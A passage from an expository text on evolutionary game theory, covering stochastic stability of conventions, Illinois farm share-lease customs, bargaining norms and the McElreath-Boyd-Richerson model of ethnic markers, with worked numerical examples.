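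Z is harder to leave than Y, because the easiest way out takes five mistakes from Z and four from Y. But a population that moves from Y to X can return with one mistake, while a population that has left Z needs nine to return.

The method works because of a theorem about random processes with a finite number of states. The relative time such a process spends in a state is found by multiplying the probabilities of the arrows in each tree leading to that state, then adding the products. An arrow's probability is proportional to ε raised to its resistance, so a tree's product is proportional to ε raised to its total resistance. When ε is tiny, the tree with the lowest total resistance has by far the largest product. In this example, the times spent in Y, X and Z are in proportion to ε⁶, ε⁹ and ε¹⁰, again leaving out constants.

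In the A/B game each tree has only one arrow. The tree for B has an arrow from A to B, which takes four mistakes, and the tree for A has an arrow from B to A, which takes six. With ten conventions there are 100 million trees for each convention, too many to draw by hand. Bokrantz notes that only a risk-dominant convention can be stochastically stable in a two-by-two game, but that this does not hold for larger games in general.

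### Two related models

Dean Foster and Young had introduced the idea of stochastic stability in 1990, when they asked where a population spends its time as random shocks become very small. Blume (1995) explains in *Population Games* that their shocks hit the population as a whole, whereas several later models put the randomness into each person's decisions. This change made it possible to answer Foster and Young's question by counting people's mistakes.

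Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached a similar answer without using sampling or memory. Their article comes immediately before Young's in the same issue of *Econometrica*. In their model, players know what the whole population is doing, and options that currently do better become more common. Each player also has a small chance of a "mutation" in every period, which serves the same purpose as Young's mistakes.

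Suppose ten people each play the A/B game with the other nine and respond to what the others did in the previous period. If all ten choose A, four of them must err at the same time to move the group to B. Leaving B takes seven errors, one more than the 60% threshold suggests, because people don't count themselves. If each person errs 10% of the time, four or more err together in about 1.3% of periods, and seven or more in about one period in 110,000. The group therefore stays in B roughly 1,400 times as long as in A.

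The two models differ more in a large population. In a town of 10,000, leaving A takes about 4,000 simultaneous mistakes in the version with full information. Adaptive play with samples of ten still takes only four, because the people who happen to hear about those four can start the change. Sandholm (1998), in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, objects that when everyone responds to the whole population, the wait for a change grows exponentially with the population's size, so in practice we should expect the first convention to last. Young's version also deals more easily with people in different roles, who may have different payoffs and options.

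Neither model favours bad conventions as such. If B's metal were worth nothing as jewellery and 3 in trade, a B-chooser who met an A-chooser would get nothing. A player who left A while everyone else kept to it would then lose 4, and one who left B in the same way would lose 3, so A would be harder to leave and would prevail.

Young's result can depend on how people learn. Bokrantz describes a variant by Sjaak Hurkens in which a person may count the same game more than once, like someone who hears one story from several friends and takes it for several events. A single mistake can then make up a person's whole sample, which is enough for people to leave either convention. Neither convention therefore has the large advantage that Young found, and both remain possible in the long run.

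### What if people make more mistakes in one convention than in the other?

The counts above determine which convention is selected only if people make mistakes about equally often in both. Bergin and Lipman (1996) question this assumption in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, using the A/B game with every payoff doubled. People have little reason to experiment when everyone chooses A, because they already earn the game's highest payoff. But when everyone chooses B, some may try A in the hope of reaching the better convention.

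Suppose that people make mistakes with probability ε when B is the better reply, but only εᵃ when A is. In samples of ten, the probability of leaving A is then proportional to ε⁴ᵃ, and the probability of leaving B is still proportional to ε⁶. If *a* is above 1.5, leaving A is rarer than leaving B, so A prevails. For instance, if people err 1% of the time when B is the better reply, they must err less than 0.1% of the time when A is for A to prevail. Bergin and Lipman derive the same limit for a large population in which everyone responds to everyone else.

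Bergin and Lipman's main theorem is much more general. For any long-run pattern that could last if nobody made mistakes, such as everyone choosing A, or a given chance of ending up in A rather than B, some set of small error rates brings the population's long-run behaviour as close to that pattern as one likes. Which convention rare mistakes select therefore depends on an assumption about how the error rates in different situations compare, and they argue that this assumption needs to be justified.

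They also show that if people err less often around A by a fixed factor, such as ten, B still prevails once mistakes are rare enough. But this result holds in the limit, and real error rates may be far from that limit. In samples of ten, again leaving out constants, a tenfold difference makes the two conventions equally stable when people err 1% of the time around B. If that rate is 10%, A is favoured by 100 to 1, and if it is 0.1%, B is favoured by 100 to 1. So a fixed difference in error rates could easily decide the outcome in a population that makes mistakes at an ordinary rate, even though it makes no difference in the limit.

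Error rates can also vary with experience. Bergin and Lipman cite a model by Blume in which people experiment less in a situation the more often they have been in it. A convention that happens to be common early on then becomes harder and harder to leave, so history again affects which convention people follow.

### Costly mistakes and mixed rules

One reply to Bergin and Lipman is that people try harder to avoid mistakes that lose them more. A lone deviator loses 2 in A and 3 in B, so mistakes should be rarer in B, which would reinforce Young's result. Ille models this by letting the error rate depend on the loss. If the rate is ε² in A and ε³ in B, for example, the four mistakes that overturn A have a probability proportional to ε⁸, and the six that overturn B have a probability proportional to ε¹⁸. Ille finds that such errors never change which convention is selected in a symmetric game,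 though they can in games where the two roles have different payoffs. Young reports the same in his 2015 survey for log-linear choice, a rule under which larger losses make a mistake less likely.

Ille also concludes, less reassuringly for the theory, that a population may stay near a mixture of A and B and never form a convention when the two thresholds are close to one half. This can happen if the chance of a mistake depends on how much a person loses by it. People then have almost no reason to avoid mistakes when the two options have nearly the same payoff, so it makes little sense to treat mistakes as very rare in that case.

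Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, considers what happens if some people choose best replies, others copy, and pairs sometimes agree to switch together. Newton's condition for a rule to lean towards B has two parts. First, people facing a given number of A-choosers must never be more likely to abandon B than people facing the same number of B-choosers are to abandon A. Second, extra B-choosers must never make a switch to B less likely. Best replies with occasional mistakes meet this condition in the A/B game. For instance, when half of the others choose each option, a B-chooser would switch only by mistake, but an A-chooser would switch on purpose.

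If everyone's rule leans towards B, then B is stochastically stable, whatever the mixture of rules. The proof builds on a 2010 theorem by Peski, which also covers any network of contacts between people. Young's result therefore holds much more widely than a model of identical people would suggest, but this depends on all the rules leaning the same way.

Some ordinary rules favour A. If people meet in pairs and everyone copies the highest earner, A can spread from a single pair of A-choosers who happen to meet, because they each earn 4, which is more than any B-chooser can earn. Under the payoff-biased imitation described earlier, A-choosers as a group had to do better on average for A to spread.

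Concern for the other person can have the same effect. Someone who leaves A while their partner stays hurts the partner more than someone who leaves B in the same way. If people give the other's payoff a weight *w* relative to their own, the losses are 2 + 4*w* for leaving A and 3 + *w* for leaving B. The loss from leaving A is larger when *w* is above one third, so fairly modest concern for others is enough to make the better convention prevail. If people cared about both payoffs equally, leaving A would take six mistakes in a sample of ten and leaving B only four. Newton's theorem does not settle what happens when some people's rules lean towards A and others' towards B.

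### How people actually err

Young wrote in 2015 that it would be useful to know how often people depart from the best reply, and whether they do so less as they gain experience. In a laboratory experiment on coordination in networks by Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax (2016), 96% of choices were best replies to what others had just done, and people departed from the best reply less often when doing so cost them more. Newton cites this study, along with Lim and Neary (2016) and Hwang and colleagues (2018), as support for the view that people play best replies with departures that are partly intentional. A departure is intentional when a person makes it toward a convention they would prefer.

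In the A/B game these two tendencies oppose each other. Sensitivity to cost favours B, because a departure costs more there. Intention favours A, because only people in B have something to gain from a change. If people departed from B 4% of the time, by the earlier count A would prevail only if they departed from A less than about 0.8% of the time. An error rate measured in one laboratory game can't be assumed to hold in another, so this only gives a rough idea of how large the difference would have to be. That difference is not absurdly large, and it would be hard to rule out that intention sometimes outweighs cost.

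### Moving to a better town

People in adaptive play cannot choose whom they meet. Oechssler (1993), in *Competition Among Conventions*, lets them move between towns and finds that the better convention wins without any mistakes. At the start, each possible convention prevails in some town. People play only with others in their own town, and in each period everyone has some chance of being able to change their town, their choice or both.

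Suppose A-town has ten residents and B-town has 990. A resident of B-town who can move earns 3 by staying and choosing B, or 4 by moving to A-town and choosing A. Nobody in A-town has a reason to leave, so everyone who is free to move ends up there. A 1% share is enough for A to spread because the A-choosers meet only one another, whereas in a single mixed population A needed a 60% share to become the better choice. Oechssler proves that if the process settles, it settles on an efficient convention in every game where deviating alone from any of the best symmetric equilibria lowers a player's payoff.

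This works even if the towns are not completely separate. Suppose a share *m* of encounters are with people from anywhere, as in the example of the two provinces. If A-town is very small, its residents earn about 4(1 − *m*) and the residents of B-town about 3. Moving to A-town therefore raises a person's payoff as long as *m* is below one quarter. Above that, A-choosers meet too many B-choosers for the move to be worthwhile.

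Oechssler's example is free trade in Europe, where more and more countries left the "protectionism" camp to join the European Community. It fits the model only loosely, because a country can't join such a group unless the members let it in. If A-town had limited room, or charged newcomers more than the move was worth to them, some people would stay in B-town and both conventions would survive. The model also assumes that somebody already follows the better convention, because moving can't create a new convention the way mistakes can in Young's model.

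In Oechssler's model, A benefits because people can leave neighbours who choose B. Having neighbours is not enough to help A if people cannot move. In Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (1993), people on a grid respond only to their immediate neighbours and tend strongly to settle on the risk-dominant choice, even without continuing mistakes.

Talking before the game can partly substitute for moving. If A-choosers have a signal that nobody else uses, they can choose A with each other and B with everyone else, and so do at least as well as the B-choosers in every encounter. Sandholm's survey reports that models of this kind select the efficient convention, but that the wait for it again grows exponentially with the population size. Oechssler sees another problem in that sending the signal does not lower a player's payoff. People who send it and then choose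 B face no pressure to stop, and it may take a long time and many coincidences for them to disappear.

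## Farm leases in Illinois: conventions that form among neighbours

Under a share lease, a tenant farms someone else's land and pays a fixed fraction of the harvest as rent. The landlord and tenant share the risk of a bad year, and the tenant still earns more by farming well. In practice the fractions vary little, even though land differs in quality and tenants differ in skill and in what they could earn elsewhere, so in theory every farm could have its own. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that the split in France and Italy was usually half and half, and that where it differed, it still didn't vary from farm to farm.

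Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, found the same uniformity in Illinois, where farming is a modern, competitive business and many tenants rent from several landowners at once. They used a 1995 survey by the state's agricultural extension service. Of its 1,704 responses, 55% described share leases and 41% cash leases. Over 98% of the share leases gave the tenant 1/2, 3/5 or 2/3 of the crop, and the usual fraction varied by region within the state.

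| Tenant's share of the corn | North (781 farms) | South (142 farms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94.8% | 14.0% |
| 3/5 | 2.3% | 31.0% |
| 2/3 | 1.7% | 53.5% |

The line between the two regions roughly follows the southern edge of the last major glaciation. Land north of it is flatter and on average more productive, so it makes sense that southern tenants get a larger fraction of a smaller crop. The uniformity within each region is harder to explain. Agronomists have rated Illinois soils by growing crops on test plots with fixed amounts of seed, fertiliser and work, which gives each farm an index of its expected yield under standard management. In Tazewell County, in the north, the best farms are almost twice as productive as the worst, yet nearly all use a half share. In Effingham County, in the south, 2/3 is the most common share, and only 1/2, 3/5 and 2/3 appear with any frequency. Shares there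 often differ between farms with the same soil and are often the same on farms with different soils.

Rounding could explain why the shares are simple fractions, but not why they don't vary more with soil quality within Tazewell or why they differ between regions on similar soils. If each landlord in Tazewell worked out a suitable share and then rounded it, the leases there would include several fractions, with smaller tenant shares on better soils. Burke and Young (2000) found in *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* that, on soils rated between 60 and 70, the tenant's share was almost always 1/2 in the north and 3/5 or 2/3 in the south.

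The larger share partly compensates tenants for larger expenses. In Young and Burke's data, 144 of the 151 tenants with a share of 3/5 or 2/3 bought all the corn seed, whereas nearly all tenants with a half share paid for half of it. Tenants' incomes after expenses are therefore a better measure of what the custom is worth to them.

### A landlord's rent and the neighbours' terms

In Young and Burke's model, a landlord wants a high rent but also prefers to use the same terms as the neighbours. If a farm's output is *s* and the tenant's share is *x*, the landlord's payoff is

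(1 − *x*)*s* + γ × (number of neighbours on the same terms),

where γ is the value of matching one neighbour. The tenant accepts only if *xs* is at least as much as they could earn elsewhere. Matching could be valuable because familiar terms save a long negotiation, and because someone who asks for unusual terms may seem difficult to work with. Only an exact match counts in the model, so a 48% share is no closer to the custom of 50% than a 70% share is.

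Suppose farms stand in a row, each landlord has two neighbours, and everyone gives the tenant 3/5 of the output. Matching a neighbour is worth 6. A landlord who cuts the tenant's share to 1/2 gains a tenth of the farm's output but loses 12 by no longer matching either neighbour. The landlord therefore keeps the custom if the farm produces less than 120 and breaks it if the farm produces more. At an output of 100, for example, the landlord would gain 10 and lose 12. If matching had no value, all these landlords would choose the half share, provided that their tenants would accept it.

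Landlords in the model sometimes choose the option with the lower payoff. They follow log-linear choice, in which the odds of choosing one option over another are *e* raised to the power of β times the difference in payoff, where β measures how strongly payoffs affect choices. With β = 1, the landlord whose farm produces 130 has a 73% chance of moving to the half share, and the one whose farm produces 100 has a 12% chance. With β = 3, the chances are 95% and about 0.25%.

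From this rule we can calculate how often each pattern of leases occurs in the long run. Young and Burke define a pattern's potential as the total rent of all landlords plus γ for each pair of neighbours on the same terms. When one landlord changes terms, the potential changes by exactly as much as that landlord's own payoff. A function with this property is called a potential function. For the farm producing 130, total rent rises by 13 and two matching pairs disappear, so the potential rises by 1, which is also the landlord's gain. The long-run probability of a pattern is proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times its potential. With β = 1, a pattern whose potential is 10 higher than another's occurs about 22,000 times as often. As β grows, the patterns with the highest potential occur almost all the time, which makes them stochastically stable.

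A pattern with a high potential isn't necessarily good for everyone. Tenants' incomes affect the potential only by ruling out leases that tenants would refuse. The potential also counts each match once, although a match benefits two landlords.

### Compression and regional customs

In the row of farms, landlords whose farms produce 60, 90 and 119 all offer the same share. Young calls this "compression", meaning that people's choices vary less than they would if nobody cared what others chose. American retirement ages are another example. After a change in the law in the early 1960s, people could retire at any age from 62 to 65 with about the same expected benefits, but retirements still clustered at 65 until well into the 1990s. Hedge funds of all sizes long charged 20% of profits. Alfred Winslow Jones, who started the first such fund in the 1940s, justified the figure by saying that Phoenician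 merchants had charged it.

Young and Burke used an imaginary state called Torusota to show why compression need not produce a single statewide custom. Its northern farms have an output of 85 or 70, its southern farms 70 or 60, and tenants can earn 32 elsewhere. Shares come in steps of 10%. If matching neighbours' terms is worth nothing, landlords do best by giving tenants 40% on the best land, 50% on the medium land and 60% on the poorest. In simulations of 200 farms with eight neighbours each, leases stayed close to these shares when a match was worth nothing. When it was worth 3, most northern leases gave tenants 50% and most southern ones 60%, with a few pockets of other terms. When it was worth 8, each region became more uniform, but the two customs did not merge.

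The north and south kept different customs because tenants on the poorest land would refuse less than 60%, so a single custom would have to be at least that high. Moving all 100 northern farms from 60% to 50% raises the rent by 7 on each medium farm and by 8.5 on each of the best farms, or 775 in total. The only loss comes from neighbours across the border no longer having matching shares. If the border were ten farms long, about 30 neighbouring pairs would straddle it, and their lost matches would offset 240 of the gain. Medium farms then have a 50% share in the north and a 60% share in the south, much as similar soils do in Illinois.

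Young calls this combination local conformity with global diversity. It can also arise by chance between communities that rarely deal with each other, as it did with which side of the road people use. Standard treatments for some medical conditions may be a better example of this than Illinois, where the soils do differ on average. These treatments vary between American regions with no significant difference in cost. Researchers disagree about whether the differences come from norms among doctors or from doctors getting better at whatever treatment their colleagues often use.

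The model fits the map of Illinois leases well, but the survey located farms only by county. Young and Burke could not check whether adjacent farms had matching terms, or estimate how much a match was worth.

### Why a change spreads faster among neighbours

Suppose every farm in the row produces 100 and every tenant gets 3/5. One landlord switches to a half share by mistake and is worse off by 2. Each adjacent landlord now has one neighbour on each custom, so would match one of them either way and would gain 10 by switching. If these three landlords are equally likely to reconsider next, there is a two-thirds chance that a neighbour follows before the first landlord switches back. Once two adjacent landlords have switched, neither gains by going back, and the half share can spread along the row without further mistakes.

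The same thing can happen in the A/B game. Someone with one A-choosing neighbour and one B-choosing neighbour earns 4 by choosing A and 5 by choosing B. In a town of 10,000 where people responded to everyone else, leaving A took about 4,000 simultaneous mistakes. If the same people stand in a ring, respond only to the two people next to them, and reconsider one at a time, a single mistake can be enough.

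In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Glenn Ellison (1993) studied how the pattern of contacts affects the speed at which conventions change. A large population that mixes uniformly tends to keep its convention. In a ring, where people interact only with those near them, the expected wait for a change stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of people. Small groups of neighbours can adopt the new convention in many places at once and keep to it while everyone around them still follows the old one.

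Kreindler and Young (2011) showed in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* that even a fully mixed population can change quickly if mistakes are common enough. Suppose everyone revises their choice in each round by the log-linear rule, and people choose a new option 5% of the time when nobody else has it. These early choices make the option a little more attractive to others. If the payoff from coordinating on the new option is twice that of the old one, its share grows slowly at first and passes one half in the 14th round. If the payoff is only 50% higher, its share stalls at about 10%, and a large population may then take a very long time to switch.

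Real networks are usually neither rings nor fully mixed, and nobody knows their exact shape. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, therefore derived guarantees for every network in which each person has at least one contact. With an initial error rate of at least 5%, a payoff gain of more than 83% is enough to limit the expected wait, whatever the network's size. With a gain of at least 150%, the new option reaches half the population, counting well-connected people more heavily, in fewer than 80 revisions per person on average. With an error rate of 5% and a gain of 200%, it takes at most 55. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks*, extended this kind of guarantee to networks where influence can run in only one direction.

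How long this takes depends on how often people reconsider. In Kreindler and Young's example, a communication technology twice as good as the old one spreads widely in less than seven months if people reconsider weekly and initially choose the best reply nine times out of ten. But landlords who reconsidered their leases once a year would take 80 years to make 80 revisions. These times are upper limits, and many networks would be faster, but a landlord's gain from a slightly different share is also much smaller than 150%.

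### Custom or better tenants?

If custom keeps shares from adjusting to soil quality, tenants on better soil should earn more without contributing more. Burke (2015) tested this in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms*, using farm accounts from 1980 to 1994. For every ten points of soil quality, a tenant's income after expenses rose by $5.60 an acre, about 15% of the median ($2,800 a year on 500 acres).

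Landlords with good land might attract better tenants, or demand more work from the ones they have. This can be checked against the test plots, which show how much yields rise with soil quality when everything else stays the same. Under basic management, one extra point of soil quality raises the corn yield by 1.04 bushels an acre. With a half share, the tenant gets half of that without doing anything extra. To offset this, the tenant would have to raise the total increase to about 2.08 bushels, making the landlord's half equal to the soil's whole contribution. The actual increase was 0.94 bushels. On soil of the same quality, an extra sixth of the crop for the tenant was associated with a yield about 2.4 bushels lower.

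Other explanations also fit the data poorly:

- **Local wages.** If good soil happened to lie near well-paid jobs, comparing farms within the same county should shrink the effect. Burke found that it did not. Average wages outside farming were also lower in the south, where tenants get the larger share.
- **Risk.** Tenants might need extra pay if incomes on good land were less predictable. Burke found no clear relationship between soil quality and the variability of income.
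- **Turnover.** Landlords might pay more to keep good tenants from leaving. Even on generous assumptions, finding a new tenant would have to cost at least $64,000 on a farm of median size to justify the extra pay, which is more than three times what such a tenant earned in a year.

Doug Allen and Dean Lueck have argued that simple shares could be the best response when it is hard to monitor how tenants use several inputs. Their explanation requires the most productive tenants to farm the most productive land, and there is no sign of that in the yields. An unobserved cause common to a whole region could still make its leases alike, but Young replies that it would be a strange coincidence if such a cause led to shares of exactly 1/2, 3/5 or 2/3.

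The comparison between regions is weaker evidence than the comparison between soils. For soil rated 65, Burke's estimates imply that a southern tenant's income after expenses was only about $2 an acre higher than a northern tenant's, and neither of the two estimated differences behind that figure is clearly distinguishable from zero. Burke also could not measure everything a landlord might value, such as care of the barns, long-term protection of the soil, or a tenant who is pleasant to deal with. The accounts covered only farms with share leases, but a landlord with excellent soil who dislikes the half share can charge a cash rent instead, as many Illinois landlords do.

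### Who gains from a uniform share

Tenants on good land gain most from a uniform share, at their landlords' expense. Burke and Young estimated that each ten points of soil quality added $14.10 an acre to the combined income of landlord and tenant, and that the tenant got $4.70 of it, or about a third. In a fully competitive market, landlords would have kept nearly all of the increase. Tenants on the poorest land in a region gain little, because the customary share gives them not much more than they could earn elsewhere.

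Burke points out that landlords benefit too, since both sides avoid the cost and ill feeling of bargaining over each lease. The custom may therefore be efficient even though it moves money from landlords to tenants. But it may also cause some waste. Yields rose less with soil quality than they did on the test plots, and Burke and Young infer that tenants put less work into better land.

In the row of farms producing 100, a landlord who switches alone to a half share loses 2. If all the landlords switched together, each would gain 10 and each tenant would lose 10. The 3/5 custom therefore benefits the tenants at the landlords' expense, and we can't tell from its survival whether the tenants' gain matters more than the landlords' loss.

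### Which terms last

In Young and Burke's model, landlords make offers that tenants can only accept or refuse. *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young 1996) studies a model in which both sides propose terms and make a deal only if their proposals match. Both sides learn from recent proposals and make occasional mistakes, much as in adaptive play. Young proves that the terms that last are efficient, meaning that no other available terms would be better for every group. They also come close to making the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible, where a group's satisfaction is what it gets as a fraction of the most it could get under any available terms.

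This happens because a group that does badly has less to lose by trying something else. Suppose the only possible tenant shares are 1/2 and 2/3, and people who fail to agree get nothing. Under the 2/3 custom, landlords get 1/3 of the crop, and they gain by proposing a half share once more than 40% of tenants would agree to it. Under the half-share custom, tenants gain by holding out for 2/3 only once more than about 43% of landlords would agree. The half share is therefore slightly harder to displace, even though nobody in the model cares about fairness.

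The difference is larger when the terms are more unequal. Young gives the example of married couples whose property can belong to the husband, to the wife, or to both. Sole ownership is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the other spouse, and joint ownership is worth 3 to each. If husbands usually own everything, wives gain by insisting on joint ownership once a quarter of men would accept it. If couples usually share, neither sex gains by insisting on sole ownership until three-eighths of the other would accept it. Joint ownership is therefore stochastically stable. Young warns against taking this too literally, and laws that gave husbands control of property did last a long time.

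The terms can also depend on how well informed each side is. Young describes a 2014 experiment by Edoardo Gallo in which groups of six people acted as buyers and bargained with a computerised seller over 17 units. In each of 50 rounds, every buyer and the seller named the amount they wanted, and both got nothing if their demands totalled more than 17. Gallo chose 17 because it can't be divided evenly into halves or thirds. The seller usually made the best reply to a sample of the buyers' past demands, but 5% of the time it demanded a random amount. Before each round, buyers saw some of the seller's recent demands on the people they were connected to.

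Gallo counted a norm as established when at least five of the six buyers demanded the same amount for four rounds in a row. This happened in 11 of the 13 groups, after 33 rounds on average, and the buyers' customary amount ranged from 9 to 14. In some groups, each buyer had four contacts and saw eight of the seller's demands. In others, one buyer was connected to all the rest, who had no other contacts and saw only two demands each. Average demands were about 10% higher in the groups where everyone had four contacts.

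Young's theory predicts this difference. Someone who sees only two demands is more easily misled than someone who sees eight, because one or two unusually high demands look like a change in what the seller expects, and so they ask for less. With only 13 groups and a programmed seller, the experiment can't show how large the effect would be between real landlords and tenants. But it suggests that a group can end up with worse terms just because its members hear less about the deals others make.

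## Ethnic markers: the model of McElreath, Boyd and Richerson

Neighbouring communities can keep different customs for a long time if few people travel between them. Lasting differences between ethnic groups are harder to explain, because people trade and marry across group boundaries and sometimes change groups, and ideas spread between groups too. Yet many groups keep their own norms, such as those about inheritance and raising children. They also keep their own markers, visible traits such as dress or dialect that strangers can use to infer which norms a person follows. Bunce and McElreath (2017), in *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*, give the example of the Fur and the Baggara of western Sudan, whose norms have stayed distinct for generations despite frequent contact. Some immigrant groups in the United States, by contrast, have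 quickly adopted the norms around them.

Mixing alone would remove such differences fairly fast. If two equally large groups exchanged 1% of their members every year, any difference between their customs would halve in about 34 years. In *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (2003), McElreath, Boyd and Richerson proposed that imitation can counteract this mixing. They also argued that the same process gives groups their markers, which help people find partners who share their norms.

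### Why cheats would spoil a marker for altruists

McElreath and colleagues think markers cannot explain altruism, which benefits someone else at the helper's expense. This goes against an older idea that markers let people direct their help to members of their own group. Suppose that giving help lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, and that altruists wear red and help anyone else in red. Two altruists who meet gain 2 each. Someone who wears red but never helps gains 3 from meeting an altruist, so people copy the cheats more often than the altruists, and red clothing soon stops predicting who will help.

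Altruism can spread only if altruists get more than their share of the help. Kinship can bring this about, and so can remembering how someone behaved last time. A marker such as clothing could also do so if only altruists could wear it, but if cheats can wear it too, they can get help without giving any.

In a simple coordination game, people do best by showing honestly which norm they follow. If people in red follow one norm and people in blue another, someone who follows the blue norm but dresses in red will mostly meet people who follow the red norm, and both sides will do worse. When people imitate the successful, a norm and its marker can therefore spread together.

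### The model

The 2003 model divides a population into several large groups. Each person has a behaviour, 1 or 0, which others can't see in advance, and a marker that everyone can see, such as red or blue clothing. The behaviour stands for beliefs about how people should act. McElreath and colleagues assume that others can't see it in advance because people follow many norms without being aware of them and need some norms only a few times in their lives. A newcomer to a village can ask about its rules but will still make serious mistakes.

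Four things happen in each period:

1. People meet in pairs within their group. If their behaviours match, each earns 1 + δ, and if not, each earns 1. With probability *e* a person meets someone at random, and otherwise they meet someone with the same marker. When *e* is 1, markers make no difference to who meets whom. When *e* is 0, people always meet their own marker.
2. People use payoff-biased imitation, copying successful people's behaviour and marker together.
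3. A share *m* of each group leaves, and migrants from neighbouring groups take their places.
4. Some people take their behaviour from one person and their marker from another. McElreath and colleagues call this recombination, and *r* measures how common it is.

The results depend on how well clothing predicts behaviour within a group. Let *p* be the share of the group with behaviour 1 and *q* the share in red. If the two traits were unrelated, a share *pq* would have both. The covariance, *D*, is the actual share with both minus *pq*. The correlation, *R*, is *D* divided by √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). *R* is 1 if everyone in red has behaviour 1 and everyone in blue has behaviour 0, and −1 if the pairing is reversed.

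### How imitation changes behaviour and clothing

In slightly simpler notation than the paper's, imitation changes the share with behaviour 1 by

Δ*p* = δ*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)[1 − (1 − *e*)*R*²].

The change is larger when a match is worth more (δ) and when both behaviours are common in the group (*p*(1 − *p*)). The factor 2*p* − 1 is positive when behaviour 1 is in the majority and negative when in the minority, so the majority's behaviour spreads. For example, with δ = 0.1 and no correlation, a 70% majority grows to about 70.8% in one period.

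The last factor is the protection markers give a minority. If clothing predicts behaviour well and people mostly meet others dressed like themselves, people with the less common behaviour mostly meet each other and lose little by being in the minority. With a correlation of 0.9 and *e* = 0.3, the majority grows only 43% as fast. If the correlation is perfect and *e* is 0, the majority stops growing.

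Clothing changes because of its association with behaviour. When the covariance is small, the share in red changes by approximately

Δ*q* ≈ δ(2 − *e*)(2*p* − 1)*D*.

If red goes with behaviour 1 and behaviour 1 is in the majority, red spreads. This happens even when *e* is 1 and nobody takes any notice of clothes, because people who copy a successful person's behaviour copy the clothes too. When *e* is 0 the effect is twice as large, since wearing red also makes it more likely that a person with behaviour 1 will meet a match. (Both formulas should strictly be divided by the average payoff, which makes little difference when δ is small.)

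Imitation can also strengthen a weak association, because people with the typical combinations of clothes and behaviour find matches more often and so earn more. The payoffs imply that this works only while both behaviours are fairly common. When *e* is 0.3, at least about a quarter of the group must follow each one. If nearly everyone behaves the same way, there is little variation for clothing to predict.

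### Why mixing two groups makes markers informative

Neither formula explains where the association between clothing and behaviour comes from. If *D* is zero, imitation does not change how common each kind of clothing is. Migration creates the first association, although it also makes the groups more alike.

Suppose 90% of the first group have behaviour 1 and 90% wear red, while in the second group both figures are 10%. The two traits are unrelated within each group. Efferson and Lalive illustrate this case in *The evolution of ethnic markers in the lab* by counting the combinations per 100 people:

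| | Behaviour 1, red | Behaviour 1, blue | Behaviour 0, red | Behaviour 0, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Second group | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Equal mixture | 41 | 9 | 9 | 41 |

In the first group, people in red and people in blue are equally likely to have behaviour 1, so clothing doesn't help anyone choose a partner. After the two groups mix in equal numbers, 82% of people have either behaviour 1 and red clothes or behaviour 0 and blue clothes. Someone in red now has an 82% chance of having behaviour 1, and someone in blue has an 18% chance. Half the mixture has behaviour 1, half wears red, and 41% has both, so the covariance between behaviour and clothing is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 and the correlation is 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 0.64.

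The clothes predict behaviour because they show where a person, or the person they learned from, probably came from. In general, migration changes the covariance by

Δ*D* = *m*[*D̄* − *D* + (1 − *m*)(*p̄* − *p*)(*q̄* − *q*)],

where the letters with bars are the values in the group the migrants come from. The first part, *D̄* − *D*, brings the association closer to the one the migrants bring with them. The second part creates a new association whenever the groups differ in both behaviour and clothing.

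The version in the paper leaves out the factor 1 − *m*. This is a good approximation when few people migrate, as in the paper's simulations, where the error is a few per cent. But for complete mixing, where *m* is one half, it gives a covariance of 0.32, and the covariance of two traits like these can never be more than 0.25.

Recombination works against migration by removing a fixed proportion of the association each period. In the equal mixture, someone who copied their clothes from one person and their behaviour from another would be as likely to have a misleading combination as a typical one.

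### From a small difference to two marked groups

The equations for all four steps are too complicated to solve exactly, so McElreath and colleagues simulated them. In one run with two groups, behaviour 1 started at 55% in the first group and 45% in the second. Blue clothing started at 80% in the first and 70% in the second, and clothing colour did not initially predict behaviour in either. In each period migrants replaced 2.5% of each group. A quarter of meetings were random (*e* = 0.25), and *r* was 0.1.

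Imitation soon increased behaviour 1 in the first group and behaviour 0 in the second. Meanwhile, migration created a link between behaviour 1 and blue, because both were more common in the first group. The link was tiny at first, since by the formula above the first round of migration creates a covariance of about 0.00024, roughly a thousandth of the largest possible value.

But this was enough to start a feedback loop. Blue spread along with behaviour 1 in the first group, and red spread along with behaviour 0 in the second. As the groups became less alike, each round of migration created a stronger link between clothing and behaviour, which made the clothing diverge faster. In the end most of the first group had behaviour 1 and wore blue, and most of the second had behaviour 0 and wore red, although most people in both groups had worn blue at the start.

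Groups may not become marked if both start with the same behaviour in the majority, because they then usually end up with the same behaviour. Too much migration has the same result. When δ is small, the equations imply that two unmarked groups can stay different only if *m* is less than about δ/6. For instance, if a match raises a person's payoff from 1 to 1.12, migrants can replace at most about 2% of each group per period.

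Groups can also differ in behaviour without differing in their markers. This happens when recombination breaks the link between marker and behaviour faster than migration and imitation create it, or when *e* is so high that having the right marker hardly helps anyone find a match. McElreath and colleagues varied the four parameters around a baseline of *m* = 0.01, *e* = 0.3, *r* = 0.01 and δ = 0.5. They never found stable differences in markers without stable differences in behaviour.

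### More groups, boundaries and mixed populations

With random starting points, groups were more likely to become marked when there were six than when there were two. Chance explains most of this. If each group is equally likely to start with either behaviour in the majority, two groups start with the same majority behaviour half the time, but six do so only about 3% of the time.

McElreath and colleagues also simulated ten groups in a ring, each exchanging migrants with the groups beside it. Behaviour 1 and its marker started out slightly more common in some parts of the ring than in others. The ring settled into two regions with opposite customs. Well inside each region, marker was almost uncorrelated with behaviour, because nearly everyone, including the migrants, had the local behaviour and marker. The correlation was strongest in the groups between the two regions, where people of both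 kinds met.

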